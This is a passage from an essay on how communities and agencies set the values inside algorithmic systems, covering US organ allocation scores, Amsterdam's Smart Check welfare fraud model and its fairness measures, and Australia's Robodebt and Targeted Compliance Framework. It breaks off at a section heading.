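*Voices in the Code* (2022), by David Robinson, describes the network's longest argument, which was over how to allocate kidneys. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates worked out a new system together between 2004 and 2014. The old one sometimes gave a young donor's kidney to an older patient with few years to live, and it also gave elderly donors' kidneys to young patients, who often needed another transplant later. Robinson told Stanford HAI that this waste was "a moral and legal problem".

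The first remedy was a measure called life years from transplant, which estimates how many more years a patient would live with a new kidney than without one. If a 30-year-old would gain 15 years and a 62-year-old would gain five, a ranking based on this measure alone puts the 30-year-old first. It would favour the younger patient in most such pairs. A 2008 proposal would have favoured younger recipients across the board.

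There is a serious case for giving the kidney to the younger patient, who would gain three times as many years of life from it and has had less life so far. But the 62-year-old's life is also at stake, and that patient may have spent longer on dialysis and would keep being passed over for younger people who joined the list later. A revised draft would have offered most kidneys to candidates within fifteen years of the donor's age, but federal officials warned that this would conflict with the law against age discrimination.

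The compromise took effect in December 2014. The fifth of candidates with the longest expected survival get priority for the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest. For the other kidneys, waiting time matters much more, and it now starts when a patient begins dialysis, even if a doctor refers the patient for a transplant years later. Age still affects the survival estimate, but this gives younger patients an advantage only for that first group of kidneys. The network gave up some life-years for a rule that people with different views about age could accept, and reaching it took a decade.

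### One score for every lung candidate

The old rules for lung allocation sorted candidates into 36 classes, partly by distance from the donor, and ranked them by medical need only within a class. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how a much sicker patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could rank below a healthier one at 249, because the boundary was at 250. The 2023 system replaced the classes with a composite score, which adds up points for each aim.

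As with the rent supplement, changing the weights can change which candidate is ranked first. In an invented example with two aims, candidate A scores 0.8 on urgency and 0.4 on expected benefit, while candidate B scores 0.5 on urgency and 0.8 on expected benefit.

| Weight on urgency | Weight on benefit | A | B | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | B |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.59 | A |

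If w is the weight on urgency, the two tie when

0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.5w + 0.8(1 − w)

This gives w = 4/7, or about 0.57. In the old lung score, urgency had twice the weight of survival after transplant, so w was about 0.67 and A would have come first. In the 2023 score, the two have equal weight, so w is 0.5 and B comes first.

The real score has more parts. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the maximum points for each before and after a change that took effect in May 2026.

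| Component | Before May 2026 | Since 7 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.17 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having once donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency (closeness to the donor) | 10 | 15 |

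The table leaves out an important choice, which is how fast the points build up within each row. If d is the number of days a candidate would probably live during the next year without a transplant, the original formula for urgency was

points = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

A candidate who would probably die at once without a transplant gets 25 points, and one who would live the whole year gets none. A candidate who would live half the year gets only 4.2, because the curve gives most of the points to the very sickest. Points for survival after a transplant follow a straight line, so a candidate who would live for half of the five years gets 12.5. The two aims have equal weights, but a candidate halfway along both scales earns about three times as many points for survival after a transplant as for urgency. The shape of the curve is as much a value choice as the weight is, and it is harder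 for outsiders to notice.

### Where the numbers came from

The committee began by asking what weights the old system had implied. The network had never examined its rules this way, so it hired a research firm, RTI International, to infer the weights from past rankings. Closeness to the donor came out at 81% and medical priority at 10%. Alcorn explains that the first figure is inflated because the analysts compared a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. At realistic distances, closeness counted for far less, though still for more than any other factor.

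In 2020, the network then ran a survey using the analytic hierarchy process. Participants saw two aims at a time and rated how much more important one was than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). The method treats these ratings as ratios. If someone rates urgency at 2 against survival and 6 against short journeys, and survival at 3 against short journeys, the implied ratio is 6 to 3 to 1, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. People's answers are rarely that consistent. If the same person had rated urgency at 4 against survival, no set of weights would fit all three answers, and the standard calculation would give about 0.69, 0.22 and 0.09.

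The survey drew 196 people. With each of six groups counted equally, they gave 22% of the weight to children, 19% to survival after a transplant, 18% to urgency and 10% to efficient placement. The committee's members had put urgency first, at 27%, and survival at 10%. Staff of procurement organisations ranked past organ donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. When comparing only urgency and survival, the general public gave 64% to survival, almost the reverse of the old rule.

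The committee used these results to choose which weights to simulate. Its second round of simulations combined two ratios of urgency to survival with efficiency weights of 10%, 15% and 20%. Maryam Valapour and colleagues compared six such scenarios with the old system. They estimated 36% to 47% fewer deaths on the waiting list, Physician's Weekly reported, with larger reductions when efficiency had less weight and urgency had more. Researchers at MIT calculated how far each weight could be raised before it stopped helping. They found, for example, that raising the weight for children above 30% would not benefit them further. The network also put a dashboard online where anyone could change the settings and see how sample lists changed.

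The experts showed people what would be lost under each choice, and changed what they measured in response to people's comments. The first simulations measured survival one year after a transplant. Some participants wrote that one year was too short, and the committee switched to five years after the statisticians showed that five-year predictions were about as reliable.

### Two corrections after launch

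*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reviews early studies of the new score, which found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. But transplant rates for candidates with blood type O soon fell. These patients can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to almost anyone, and the new rules no longer favoured candidates with the same blood type as the donor. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha, who works at one of the network's member organisations, says the simulations had underestimated the effect. In September 2023 the network raised the points for type O to the maximum of five, and the rates improved.

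The second correction was much more controversial. Procurement organisations sometimes skip people on the list and place an organ with someone lower down, which makes the carefully debated ranking less useful. In October 2025 HRSA reported that this had become more common for lungs since the new score began. Its officials argued that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation most. A plausible explanation is that the top of the list now contained patients at many distant hospitals, and hurried coordinators gave up working through it.

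The Board told the lung committee to look for a fix. The committee said in October that it opposed any change likely to increase deaths on the waiting list (OPTN, 2025). Minutes of its November meeting show why members were reluctant to act (OPTN, 2025). Skipping had already started to fall without a change to the score. One member pointed out that each hospital gets an hour to reply and then half an hour per patient, so the first twenty names could take eleven hours however close together the hospitals were. A statistician warned that short candidates, who are more often women, already struggle to get lungs, and that also having type O blood multiplies the disadvantage.

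Twelve members recommended no change during a monitoring period. The vice chair then asked for a second choice in case the Board insisted on a change. Nine picked an efficiency weight of 15% with a new distance curve, and three abstained. Simulations suggested this option would shorten the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and reduce the median number of hospitals among the first 25 names from 16 to 14. Simulated deaths rose slightly, but within the margin of uncertainty.

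Three days later the Board adopted the second choice as an emergency action, by 30 to 2 (OPTN, 2025). The resolution includes the new percentage but not the new curve, which matters more. Under the old formulas, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 fewer points than one 400 miles away. Under the new formula the difference is 9 points, nearly twice what a candidate can get for having type O blood.

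Those points can be converted into urgency. Suppose two candidates differ only in distance and urgency, and the nearer one, at 400 miles, would survive the whole year without a transplant. Before the change, the candidate at 1,000 miles tied with the nearer one if she would probably live about 275 days without a transplant. Now she ties only if she would probably live about 100. The simulations suggest that few deaths overall depend on cases like this, but the phrase "from 10% to 15%" alone doesn't show how large the shift is.

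The Board had some good reasons to act. Somebody needs the authority to change a score that isn't working, and the Board set its change to expire twelve months after it took effect. The network also promised the committee monthly figures on deaths, transplants and skipping, many of them broken down by blood type and height. The emergency procedure is harder to defend. The change took effect on 7 May 2026, more than five months after the vote, and the network opened public comment only on 20 May (OPTN, 2026). The Board had time to consult the public first, and, as Sinha points out, the delay is evidence that the matter was less than an emergency.

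The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, said that nearly 350 people had used its website to comment before the July deadline. Some organisations play down the problem of skipping, but LifeLink of Florida, which recovers organs, wrote in its comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2026) that it "warrants thoughtful attention". OPTN (2026) listed no vote on the weights for the Board's meeting on 20 August. Unless the Board acts, the change will lapse in May 2027.

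### Who took part, and how long it took

The lung survey was more open than anything in the Allegheny case, but only 196 people took part, and they spent an average of eight minutes on it. Transplant hospital professionals made up 44% of participants and patients 31%, an unusually high share for the network. Alcorn told the committee that "this is not a public opinion survey". He presented the results both with every person counted equally and with every group counted equally. Neither method is neutral, since the first lets hospital staff dominate and the second gives a handful of people in a small group as much say as all the patients together.

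Most patient participants had already received an organ or were relatives of someone who had. Patients whose doctors never referred them for a transplant are much harder to reach, and the score doesn't help them because it ranks only people on the waiting list. An agency that wants to hear from the people its system affects has to seek them out, as Amsterdam did when it consulted benefit recipients about its fraud model.

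A seat on the Board does not guarantee influence either. The American Society of Transplantation reported that eight Board members who represented patients and donors had resigned during the federal overhaul of the network. They wrote in their letter that their voices "go unheard".

Public deliberation is also slow. The Board chose the general approach for lungs in December 2018, and the score came into use more than four years later. The kidney rules took a decade. People died on the waiting list during those years, and some of them might have lived under the new rules, so slow deliberation is not necessarily the humane option. A benefits agency could not spend ten years on each threshold, but it could follow the lung committee in limiting public debate to the few numbers that matter most, using simulations to show the trade-offs of each setting.

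### Predictions that no one voted on

Survey participants could say how much urgency should count, but not how urgent any patient's case was. The score takes urgency from statistical models that use inputs such as oxygen needs, kidney function and how far the patient can walk in six minutes. Errors in these models can matter as much as the weights. With equal weights, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.65. If the model has underestimated A's urgency and the true figure is 0.9, A should also score 0.65, which makes a tie. Doctors and statisticians have to find errors like this because people at a public meeting can't.

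Some choices inside the models are about values, though, and the UK's liver allocation system shows how easy they are to miss. Since 2018 the UK has offered livers nationally, using a score that estimates how much a transplant would add to each patient's survival. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the system appears to discriminate by age, and that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver however ill they are.

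One cause is that the score counts only the next five years. Suppose a younger patient would probably live for 4 of those years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, a gain of 0.8, while an older patient would live for 2 without and 4 with, a gain of 2. The older patient comes first, even if the younger one would go on to live for another thirty years. A statistician may have good reasons to stop at five years, since longer forecasts are less reliable. But the choice also determines how much a young person's future counts, which American kidney patients and doctors argued about openly for years.

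The American lung score also uses a five-year horizon. It gives children separate, visible points, which a 25-year-old joining the list does not get. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct a lung transplant programme in Florida, argue in their comment to the network that the weight on long-term survival already puts older patients with scarred lungs at a disadvantage. A longer horizon would probably help the young and hurt the old. Choosing the horizon therefore favours one age group over another, and the committee was right to treat it as a question for discussion.

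### Voting on the numbers

The survey method has a weakness that the network could do little about. Anyone who wants short journeys to count for more can answer 9 every time, and the exaggeration shifts the average in their favour. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests borrowing better methods from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences. It proposes that the people an AI system affects should agree in advance on which measures it must pass and the minimum result for each, and that nobody should deploy the system until it passes.

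To choose the measures, they suggest multi-winner voting, in which voters pick a fixed number of options from a longer list. Some of these methods give a minority group a fair share of the winners, so a tenants' association might get one measure it cares about even if the agency's staff outnumber it. To set the numbers, they suggest methods based on the median. Suppose five groups want efficiency weights of 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15. The mean and the median are both 10. If the last group pretends to want 40, the mean rises to the 15 it actually wants, but the median stays at 10.

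This works well for a single threshold. Weights are harder because they have to add up to 100. If three people divide 100 points between three aims as 80-10-10, 10-80-10 and 10-10-80, the median for each aim is 10 and the total is 30. Someone then has to scale the medians up to 100, and a voter who expects that can once again gain by exaggerating. Choosing measures and thresholds together is harder still, and Bachmann and colleagues know of no earlier work on it.

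They also accept that some groups may deserve more say than others, and want people to decide that democratically too, perhaps through a council with expert advice. Their proposal has not yet been tested. It also does not cover monitoring systems in use, which they regard as a matter for wider governance. But the fall in transplants for type O patients was noticed only after the lung score was in use.

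## Choosing a definition of fairness: Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Researchers could disagree about whether Allegheny County's tool was fair partly because nobody had settled which gap between groups mattered. Amsterdam tried to settle that in advance for Smart Check, a model it developed between 2019 and 2023 to pick out welfare applications to investigate. Officials chose a measure of fairness, tested the model against it and corrected the model when it did badly. The city dropped Smart Check after trying it on live applications.

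Outsiders could check much of this. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that investigates government algorithms, asked the city for documents and code in 2023 and received them at once, according to its account in *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The newsroom worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them and returned the totals. The accuracy of the results therefore depends on the city's honesty, though the journalists found no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

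### Fewer investigations, better aimed

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes anything suspicious to the enforcement department. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, cited in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In those cases, he said, the city may have "wrongly harassed people". Missing an error also does harm, because people who are overpaid have to return the money. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

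The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer applications and be right more often. It projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out nationality and gender, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which roughly adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. The model labelled applications that scored above 0.56 "worth investigating". According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee then checked whether the application deserved an investigation, a second investigated, and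 a third person in another department made the decision.

That label, the model's target variable, was weak. It came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, director of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such records would reproduce old biases. Allegheny County ran the same risk with its foster care records. This could happen even if the model had no data on ethnicity, because other facts about a person tend to go with it.

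### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the city's first model that show how much depends on the way one counts errors.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Of everyone in the group, how many does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
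| False discovery rate | Of those flagged, how many had nothing worth investigating? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Of everyone in the group, how many does the model flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of those with nothing worth investigating, how many does the model flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures suggest that the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate suggests the opposite, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

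Officials chose the false positive share because they had considered what a needless investigation does to a person and wanted every group to bear that burden equally. They thought the false discovery rate gave too much weight to the model's efficiency. The choice is reasonable and easy to explain to residents.

The city's measure, the false positive share, also understates the gap for honest applicants. By that measure, the figure for non-Dutch applicants was 1.3 times the figure for Dutch ones. But among applicants whose papers were in order, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. The ratios differ because the false positive share divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need a closer look. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the comparison needed a closer look, against 47% of the Dutch ones. If the city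 had brought both groups to a share of 13.7%, the model would still have flagged about 34% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong, against 26% of Dutch ones.

The measure also doesn't count missed errors, although the project was partly meant to prevent the debts they lead to. All four measures rely on staff's judgement of which applications deserved investigation, so they could all miss a bias in that judgement.

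No elected body debated the choice of measure. City council members first heard about the project in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot. That October, in a report on Amsterdam's algorithms, the city's audit office urged the executive (the mayor and aldermen) to decide for itself whether algorithms were fair, and advised it to discuss with the council how certain the city should be that a model is free of bias. After the pilot had ended, the executive accepted this advice in its written reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), and promised that high-risk algorithms would come to it for approval.

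### Why all the gaps cannot close at once

A better model would not necessarily have removed the conflict between these measures. A formula connects four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p is the base rate, the proportion of applications that really are worth investigating.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the proportion of those applications that the model flags.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of flags that are correct, so 1 − PPV is the false discovery rate.
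- FPR is the false positive rate from the table.

As a proportion of the whole group, correct flags make up p × TPR. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the false positive share, and dividing that by 1 − p, the proportion with nothing wrong, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 20% of applications in group A and 10% in group B are worth investigating. In each group, the model finds 60% of these applications, and half of its flags are correct. In group A it flags 120 people correctly and 120 wrongly. The false positive rate is 15%, because it wrongly flags 120 of the 800 people with nothing wrong. In group B it flags 60 people correctly and wrongly flags 60 of the 900 with nothing wrong, a rate of 6.7%. The city's measure divides the wrong flags by all applicants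 in the group, which gives 12% for group A and 6% for group B.

In both groups, half of the model's flags are correct and it finds 60% of the problem applications, yet an honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group B. The designers can lower group A's false positive rate to 6.7% to match group B's, but then the model's results must differ between the groups in another way. If half of the flags in group A are still correct, the model can find only 27% of the problem applications there. If it still finds 60%, then 69% of its flags in group A must be correct, which makes a flag stronger evidence of a problem in group A than in group B.

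When two groups have different base rates and predictions are imperfect, a useful model cannot have the same positive predictive value, true positive rate and false positive rate for both groups, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept. Lighthouse Reports compares this to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one bias always increases another. That is slightly too strong, since a better model can sometimes narrow several gaps together.

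### Correcting the first model

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

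The city applied the same measure to its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers' decisions showed a different pattern, with more wrong flags for women and for Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the designers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the training data between nationality and the label, which recorded whether an application had deserved investigation. It therefore also weakened the link between the label and any facts that stood in for nationality.

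The correction almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's measure. But the city had tried to correct only for nationality, so the gap between men and women remained. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap grew. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. Flags on non-Dutch applicants had already been right more often, and the model now probably needed stronger evidence to flag them. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Choosing which groups to compare is therefore another value judgement.

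Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that even after the correction, the model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Each narrower group contains fewer people, which makes unfair treatment harder to detect.

### The pilot

Officials were still encouraged. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth a closer look. The city reported in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The live pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the register, or between June and August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

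| Who screened | More wrong flags by nationality | More wrong flags by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also missed its main goal. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed.

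The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data had the label "worth investigating", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A model trained on so many problem cases overestimates how common they are, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Raising it would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to account for, and Lighthouse Reports offers no firm explanation.

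The city's own account of the pilot is more favourable. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), published on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The first claim conflicts with the journalists' findings, and it is unclear what the model was compared with. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had completely replaced the old screening, so there was nothing to compare it with during those months. According to the Pulitzer Center article, however, a human reviewed the same applications.

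Her second claim is more plausible. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, or 80 men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 women were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The pilot clearly failed to show that the model was fair, but it is weaker evidence that the model was biased against women. A longer trial might have settled whether it was.

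### The objection to the purpose

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project, but the people it would screen had not. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, first saw the plan in the autumn of 2021. The designers responded to its comments by using fewer variables and removing age, but in March 2022 the council still told the city to stop.

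According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the council gave three reasons. It considered it discriminatory to treat a personal characteristic such as age as a sign of fraud, and disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a few irregularities. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. Dropping a variable addressed only part of the first reason.

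In its letter, the council said around 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would have scored 1,600 people in the pilot to find about 48 fraudulent applications. This comparison somewhat overstates the case against the model, because the model also looked for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt, and caseworkers already read every application. Still, the council was asking whether the city should search for suspects this way at all, and the city could not answer that with a bias test.

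Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed. "There was too much emotion in that group", he told reporters. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, also thought the council would not have agreed. "We distrusted it from the start", she said. But an objection can be emotional and still correct, and the council had warned of discrimination a year before the pilot.

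Amsterdam consulted the council two years after design work had begun, and the council could get a variable removed but could not get the project stopped. Its position was common. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on public participation in AI projects and reports that most participation happens after the main design decisions, and that most projects inform or consult people without giving them any control. Value sensitive design does not change this if the project's purpose is already fixed.

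Better explanations of the model's decisions would not have satisfied the council either. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) asked 14 experts in AI regulation and design to consider the French family benefits agency's fraud algorithm. The experts stressed that explanations and rights to challenge decisions are ineffective if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values those safeguards serve. A claimant who appeals her score can't use the appeal to dispute the decision to score everyone.

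De Zwart asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. A false positive would do little harm, as with Allegheny County's offers of early support.

*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), advice written for the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit, takes a position between banning such models and trusting careful design. It accepts the profiling of people who already receive welfare, on conditions that include explainable models and random samples alongside the profiling. A random sample would have helped Amsterdam, because its training data covered only people whom someone had chosen to investigate. The city could not tell from that data how often everyone else made mistakes.

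### Did stopping show failure or success?

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. He later said it would have been "very difficult to justify" continuing after a pilot had shown enormous bias. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about twelve more months to test and refine the model. Council members asked for a technical briefing, and on 17 April 2024 they agreed with the alderman.

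The project failed to produce a fair model. It cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and the experts who gave their approval did not predict what happened in the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, thought the many protocols had obscured political questions the city had never debated, such as what kind of profiling is justified. She also wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to residents in person.

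Amsterdam's trial worked fairly well as a way of finding out whether to use the model. The city tested the model before relying on it, published its work, and had a politician willing to act on bad results. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never tested its own welfare model for unfair treatment of vulnerable groups. The national childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk algorithm contributed to false accusations against tens of thousands of parents, went on for years, while Amsterdam's trial ended after a few months. The people who designed Amsterdam's tests deserve credit for that, even if they were sorry about the result.

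The reason for stopping is more open to question. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the alderman ended the project because the city could not rule out unintentional discrimination "with certainty". No model could meet that standard, so the city could have known before the pilot that this one would fail it. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that preventing discrimination completely is almost impossible, and that one can only really establish it after it has occurred. She concludes that governments should deal with its deeper causes.

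Caseworkers would fail the same test. By stopping, the city returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why AI systems should meet a higher standard than officials. A model's errors reach everyone at once, which justifies more caution, but it doesn't justify failing to address a measured bias among caseworkers. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

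When reporters asked van der Vliet about discrimination by caseworkers, she replied that her group had always said it existed. She could consistently oppose both that discrimination and the model, since she wanted applicants to face less suspicion from either. It is harder for the city to be consistent. It had ended the project because it considered an unequal burden of needless investigations serious enough to do so, and it therefore had good reason to keep measuring the burden created by its caseworkers' decisions.

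### What other people think recipients want

*Automatically disadvantaged* (Max Planck Society, 2025) reports research that casts doubt on whether politicians can judge for themselves what welfare recipients would accept. Mengchen Dong and colleagues, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics, surveyed more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a human official's decision after a longer wait, such as eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting a claim.

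Many people would trade a little accuracy for speed, but benefit recipients were markedly more reluctant than others to let AI decide. Some participants also had to guess how the other group felt. People who did not receive benefits overestimated recipients' trust in AI, and in the British survey they did so even when they could earn a bonus for accurate guesses. Recipients were more accurate in guessing the other group's views. Telling people that they could appeal to a human official raised trust only slightly.

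These were hypothetical choices about rejected claims, whereas Smart Check selected applications for investigation, so the findings apply to Amsterdam only indirectly. But they show why an ordinary opinion poll is a poor substitute for asking recipients. About 20% of the American sample received benefits, roughly in line with the population, so an average over everyone would mostly reflect the views of people the system will never assess.

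Asking is useful only if the designers can learn from the answers. Kinder and colleagues (2023), in *Local public services and the ethical deployment of artificial intelligence*, studied AI in two Finnish cities that describe themselves as centres for its ethical use. They suggest that cities can avoid unethical results if they involve citizens in developing services and devote a lot of time to helping users and technical partners learn from each other. The sample is small and favourable, since both cities have a reputation to protect, but the advice fits what happened in Amsterdam.

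City staff worked hard to explain Smart Check to the Participation Council, and they learned from the council that age should not be in the model. Van der Vliet and other advocates also described the problems with welfare itself to anyone who asked: benefits lagged behind prices, officials distrusted claimants, and people had to document every change that might affect their eligibility. Constant paperwork leads to mistakes, so simplifying the documentation rule might have prevented some of the errors that Smart Check was looking for, although much of the rulebook is national and Amsterdam could not have changed it alone.

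## When software removes discretion the law requires: Australian welfare payments

Amsterdam could choose between several defensible measures of fairness, but every agency must obey the law, even if nobody mentions it to the software's designers. Australia has twice run welfare software that broke the law. In the scheme known as Robodebt, the software used a calculation the law did not allow, and in the later Targeted Compliance Framework, it skipped a decision the law required.

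### A year's income divided by 26

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the government's welfare payment service, which used the reports to work out each payment. The tax office recorded the total that each employer had paid the person over a longer period, often a year. From 2015 to 2019 the Robodebt scheme compared the two records. If they did not match and the person did not explain why, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights it covered and treated the result as what the person had earned in each fortnight.

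In an invented example, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $100 a fortnight freely and then loses 50 cents of benefit for each extra dollar. Mia works for the first half of the year at $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 in each. Her income for the year is $26,000, or $1,000 a fortnight on average. If she had really earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, she would have been entitled to

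$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

The software therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights. She gets a demand for $5,850, although she owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate only for people with steady pay, which people who move on and off benefits rarely have. It was unlawful because entitlement depended on the income of each fortnight, and a person owed a debt only if the government had overpaid them, which an average cannot prove. Dividing annual income by 26 also changed the legal meaning of income, which only Parliament had the power to do. The scheme left recipients to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were several years old.

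Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would require new legislation. By the time the government conceded the point in court, in November 2019, it had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear route to review, plain explanations of how each system works, and published rules and algorithms that outside experts could examine. It also suggested giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

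### From "must" to "may"

When the Royal Commission reported, another part of the welfare system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, had been cancelling payments unlawfully for fifteen months. The framework, introduced in July 2018, penalises job seekers who miss appointments, apply for too few jobs or fail to meet other conditions of their benefit. It covered about 641,000 people a month in late 2024, according to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a review the government commissioned.

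A person who fails to meet a requirement without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits in six months, and two reviews of whether the requirements are reasonable for them, they enter the "penalty zone". The first failure in that zone costs them one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, their payment is cancelled, and they must wait at least four weeks without money and apply again. The benefit is already below the poverty line before any penalty.

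Contracted employment firms record most of the failures. Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, investigates failures in the penalty zone. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the software.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets out how the law changed. Until April 2022, the law said an official "must" reduce or cancel a person's payment after finding that they had persistently failed to meet the requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament changed "must" to "may". The government's explanatory memorandum to the bill said officials could now decide against a penalty that would have no practical effect or was "otherwise not the appropriate response". It gave the example of someone who missed a morning appointment but came in later that day.

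| Question | Law until April 2022 | Law since April 2022 | Practice until July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person have a reasonable excuse? | An official decides | An official decides | An official decided |
| If not, is cancellation the right response? | Cancellation is compulsory | The decision-maker must consider it | Nobody considered it, and the software cancelled the payment |

The two questions can have different answers. A woman who simply forgot an appointment has no excuse, but an official might well decide not to cancel her payment if losing four weeks' income would make her homeless.

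### What staff believed they were deciding

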